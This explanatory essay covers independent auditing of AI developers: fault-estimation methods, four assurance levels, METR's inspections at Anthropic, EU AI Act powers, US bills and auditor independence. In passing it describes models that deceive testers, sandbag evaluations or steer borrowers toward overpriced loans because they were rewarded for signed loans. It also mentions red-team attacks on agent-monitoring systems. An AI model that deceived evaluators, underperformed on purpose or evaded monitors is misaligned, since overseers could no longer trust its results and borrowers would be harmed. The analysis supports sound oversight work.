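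A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose suppliers release models with 100 faults between them. Ten are loud, and users notice them all within a week. The other 90 are quiet, and each has a 2% chance of being discovered in any month. After a year, people will have found about 19 of the quiet faults, so the public record will contain 29 faults and omit 71. About a third of the recorded faults will have been found within a week, compared with a tenth of all the faults.

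Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish that they can't see, and software engineers have borrowed their solution. The bank could hire two teams to examine the loan assistant separately. If the first team finds *n*_1 faults, the second finds *n*_2, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*_1 × *n*_2 / *m*.

If one team finds 20 faults and a second finds 15, with 10 in common, the second team has found half of the first team's faults. Its 15 faults are therefore probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. Together the teams have found 25 different faults, so about five remain undiscovered.

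The estimate assumes that every fault is equally hard to find and that the teams work independently. If both teams only chat with the assistant, they will tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, and the estimate will be too low. The bank would do better to have one team chat with the assistant and the other compare its recommendations across several thousand invented borrowers.

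## Confidential inspection by outside auditors and regulators

The bank's two teams can examine only what the supplier lets them see. A contract or law can require the supplier to give a qualified outsider more access, for example to training records, unreleased models and the staff who made the decisions. The outsider's inspection then gives buyers a better reason to believe the supplier's other promises.

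### Why publishing more would not be enough

Brundage and colleagues want developers to publish more, but they expect public evidence to become less useful over time. Developers may keep some dangerous models for internal use, where no customer can test them. Developers also have reason to withhold details about misuse, because criminals can read safety reports. As systems combine several models, outsiders can learn less from the final answer about what produced it. A capable model might also deceive its testers or underperform on purpose.

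They also warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from an audit of one product. A developer typically runs many models at once, including test versions, internal tools and versions retrained for particular customers. An auditor could correctly report that the best-known model is well controlled without ever seeing the version the bank uses with its borrowers.

Some of the paper's many contributors stand to gain from more auditing. Three were at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and two were at the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate. But the paper states plainly that most audits can establish little.

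### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how much it can rule out. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors see | What they can catch | What can escape them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
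| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some access to internals; samples of training logs and data; decision records; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; ignored release rules | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; the training data; any relevant person or process | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
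| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; data centres, inspected at short notice; samples of the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 the paper described level 1 as the peak of current practice and projected that level 2 would become possible by mid-year. Level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible, though the paper said heavy investment might make them ready in early and late 2027, respectively. It recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers, meaning those within about a year of the best models, and level 2 as the next goal for the leaders.

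The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. A level 2 auditor who asks for a sample of training logs could miss a model the company never mentioned. To rule that out, the auditor has to account for the company's computing power and ask what any unexplained part was used for.

The bank's supplier charges $200,000 a year, so even a level 1 audit would cost more than the contract. If a thousand banks use the same model, a $1 million level 2 audit costs $1,000 per bank. That audit could also catch the loan-steering at its source, if the sampled training records showed that the supplier had rewarded the model for signed loans. But the proposal covers companies that train frontier models or significantly extend their abilities. A small vendor that adapts someone else's model for lending would probably fall outside it,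 and the fault may lie in that adaptation.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

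The inspection concerned research speed, which matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to understand each one. It was not a search for alignment failures. For a buyer, the case mainly shows what a well-placed outsider can learn and what the public can read afterward.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Its main statistical estimate was 1.9 times, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

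The private version of Anthropic's August risk report gave METR information that the public wording left out. The public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the version METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. It added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Nothing in the public sentence was false, but a reader without the private version could easily have imagined a figure well below two.

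METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagrees about the margin, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Much of METR's evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. The inspection resembled level 2 in its length and use of interviews, but it fell short of level 3, which requires that inspectors be free to look anywhere.

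### Who decides what the public reads

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's findings, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. In return, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take the conclusion largely on trust, but they can use the table to see which parts rest on evidence that was withheld.

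Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under worse terms in the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered a subject much closer to alignment failures. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

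A company's power to veto publication reduces what outsiders can infer from published reviews, even if the company never uses it. Suppose auditors write ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies block three of the critical ones. The public would see one critical review out of seven, or 14% instead of 40%. The overall picture would be wrong even though every published review could be completely honest.

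The terms improved in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like that of employees. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

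Other companies have accepted similar inspections. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information. They also let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed.

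The most practical results have come from shorter and narrower exercises. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The company's engineers can reproduce and fix a vulnerability, unlike an estimate of research speed.

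### What European law lets regulators demand

All these inspections depended on the companies' consent. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers over general-purpose models.

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from a developer. The technical documentation that developers must keep covers the training process, the data sources and what the model "is designed to optimise for". An inspector would need that last item to find out whether the model was rewarded for signed loans.

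If the documents are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. The Commission can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. It may appoint independent experts and request access through the supplier's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Article does not mention model weights, though that wording seems broad enough to include them.

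A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The regulator does not have to prove that a customer lost money, and a liability cap in a contract does not reduce the fine.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Many models that companies already use are still in a transition period, because developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how readily the Commission will demand access or how well its evaluators will use it.

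The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits developers of systemic-risk models to using qualified independent evaluators as well as their own. The two main exceptions are for a model that is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed, and for a developer that looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is understandable while there are so few auditors, but it means the shortage weakens the commitment just when more models need examining. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

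Open-source models are partly exempt. The developer need not prepare the technical documentation or give a similar package to companies that build on the model, provided that the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and the developer publishes the weights and information on the architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations.

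DeepSeek's R1 probably falls below that line. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters in use by the number of training tokens and by six. R1's base model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24,

about a third of the threshold. R1's later training added more, but probably not enough to triple the total. The exemption assumes that publishing a model makes some of the paperwork unnecessary. For an open-weight model, whose training data stays private, this is only partly true.

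These duties also may not apply to the bank's own supplier. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model usually counts as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and teaching a model to recommend loans takes far less.

### American proposals to put evaluators inside AI companies

The United States has no equivalent law. Anthropic notes that companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in 2026, but such a pledge gives buyers little they can enforce.

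Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law by December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the news site Transformer. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

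The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards combining liability with inspection. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Depending on the final wording, borrowers might then have a claim against the developer that isn't limited by the cap in the bank's contract, because they never signed it. But the Act is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If that delay applies to the evaluators, they could not start work before the middle of 2028.

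American regulators already embed inspectors at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervisors when he promised in September to admit outside evaluators. The comparison makes the current arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot order its supervisors to leave.

### Secrets and stolen weights

A developer that opens its files to outsiders may lose trade secrets, or even its model weights. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models and spent a large amount of METR's credit. Others later probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

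An auditor seldom needs to take the model's weights away, because it can work in the developer's offices on the developer's machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic. Companies already let outsiders see secrets during mergers, when a separate "clean team" studies confidential files and reports only its conclusions. Developers aren't perfectly secure either. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have had research secrets stolen.

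But auditors who use the developer's equipment may reveal their tests to the developer, which could then train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that hide the tests from the developer and the model from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one with special Nvidia hardware, though only on small models that no customer uses. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could in principle do more, but they still take too much computing power to be practical at scale.

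Redactions need to be checked too. When METR reviewed another of Anthropic's reports in March 2026, it read the full text and judged each of the five redactions. METR (2026) asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had reasonably weighed them against the public interest, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues would add arbitration when the auditor and company disagree, and would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, which would at least let someone other than the company know what was withheld from the public.

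### Independence and authority

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no power that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some people with such ties.

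METR's record is better than this suggests. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument in an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The November findings were also uncomfortable for Anthropic, and an evaluator that had lost its independence would be unlikely to publish either set of findings.

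The complaint about authority is harder to answer. METR can criticise a release but cannot stop one, and it needs Anthropic's goodwill to return next year. An auditor that takes no fee from the company it audits avoids one conflict of interest, but it can still lose its access after a harsh report.

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that people who move between a developer and an auditor wait before working on audits involving both, and that at level 3 someone other than the company pay for the audit. They also propose that a non-profit body whose standards the government approves inspect the auditors and be able to remove their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit, oversees American financial auditors. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should treat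 the refusal as evidence against it.

Some of these rules don't suit a small industry well. Other professions treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's income as a threat to its independence. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. A legal right of access would do more than any of these safeguards, because the auditor could return without an invitation. The European Commission's experts have that right, but they also need the skill to use it, as Britain's inspectors had with Huawei.

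### Too few auditors, and reports that go out of date

METR's work at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks) and covered one question. Suppose ten developers each needed an inspection of that size twice a year for each of the four kinds of risk in the auditing proposal: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence. That would take 2,200 person-weeks a year, or about 48 people working 46 weeks each.

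Forty-eight is a small number for an industry of this size, and money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Suitable people are scarcer. They need to understand frontier models well enough to notice what a company has left out, and many people with that knowledge own shares in an AI company. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and letting large accounting firms work with specialists. They also worry that auditors could face lawsuits far larger than their fees and so refuse the riskiest clients. They propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but if that protection is too generous, neither the auditor nor the developer may have to pay when a model causes harm.

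Even a good audit can go out of date quickly. Suppose a supplier changes its service every two weeks, and each change has a 5% chance of making a particular finding untrue. The chance that the finding still holds after *k* changes is 0.95^*k*. A finding from the first day of an eleven-week inspection would have a 77% chance of being true on the last day, after five changes. After a year, the chance would be 26%.

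Continuous auditing tries to match the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor the model's behaviour and the filters around it for changes. Each certificate would name the version and settings it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if something important changed.

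The bank's contract could require the supplier to report any downgrade within a day and allow the bank to stop using the assistant until the auditor has looked again. The bank would first have to define an important change, and Brundage and colleagues find no consensus yet on how to do that. Letting the supplier decide what counts as "material" would invite the same arguments as GSA's clause. A numerical threshold would be easier to enforce. The auditor could repeat its test with the same several thousand invented borrowers after every update, and the certificate could lapse if the share of borrowers the assistant steers to an overpriced loan rose by more than two percentage points.
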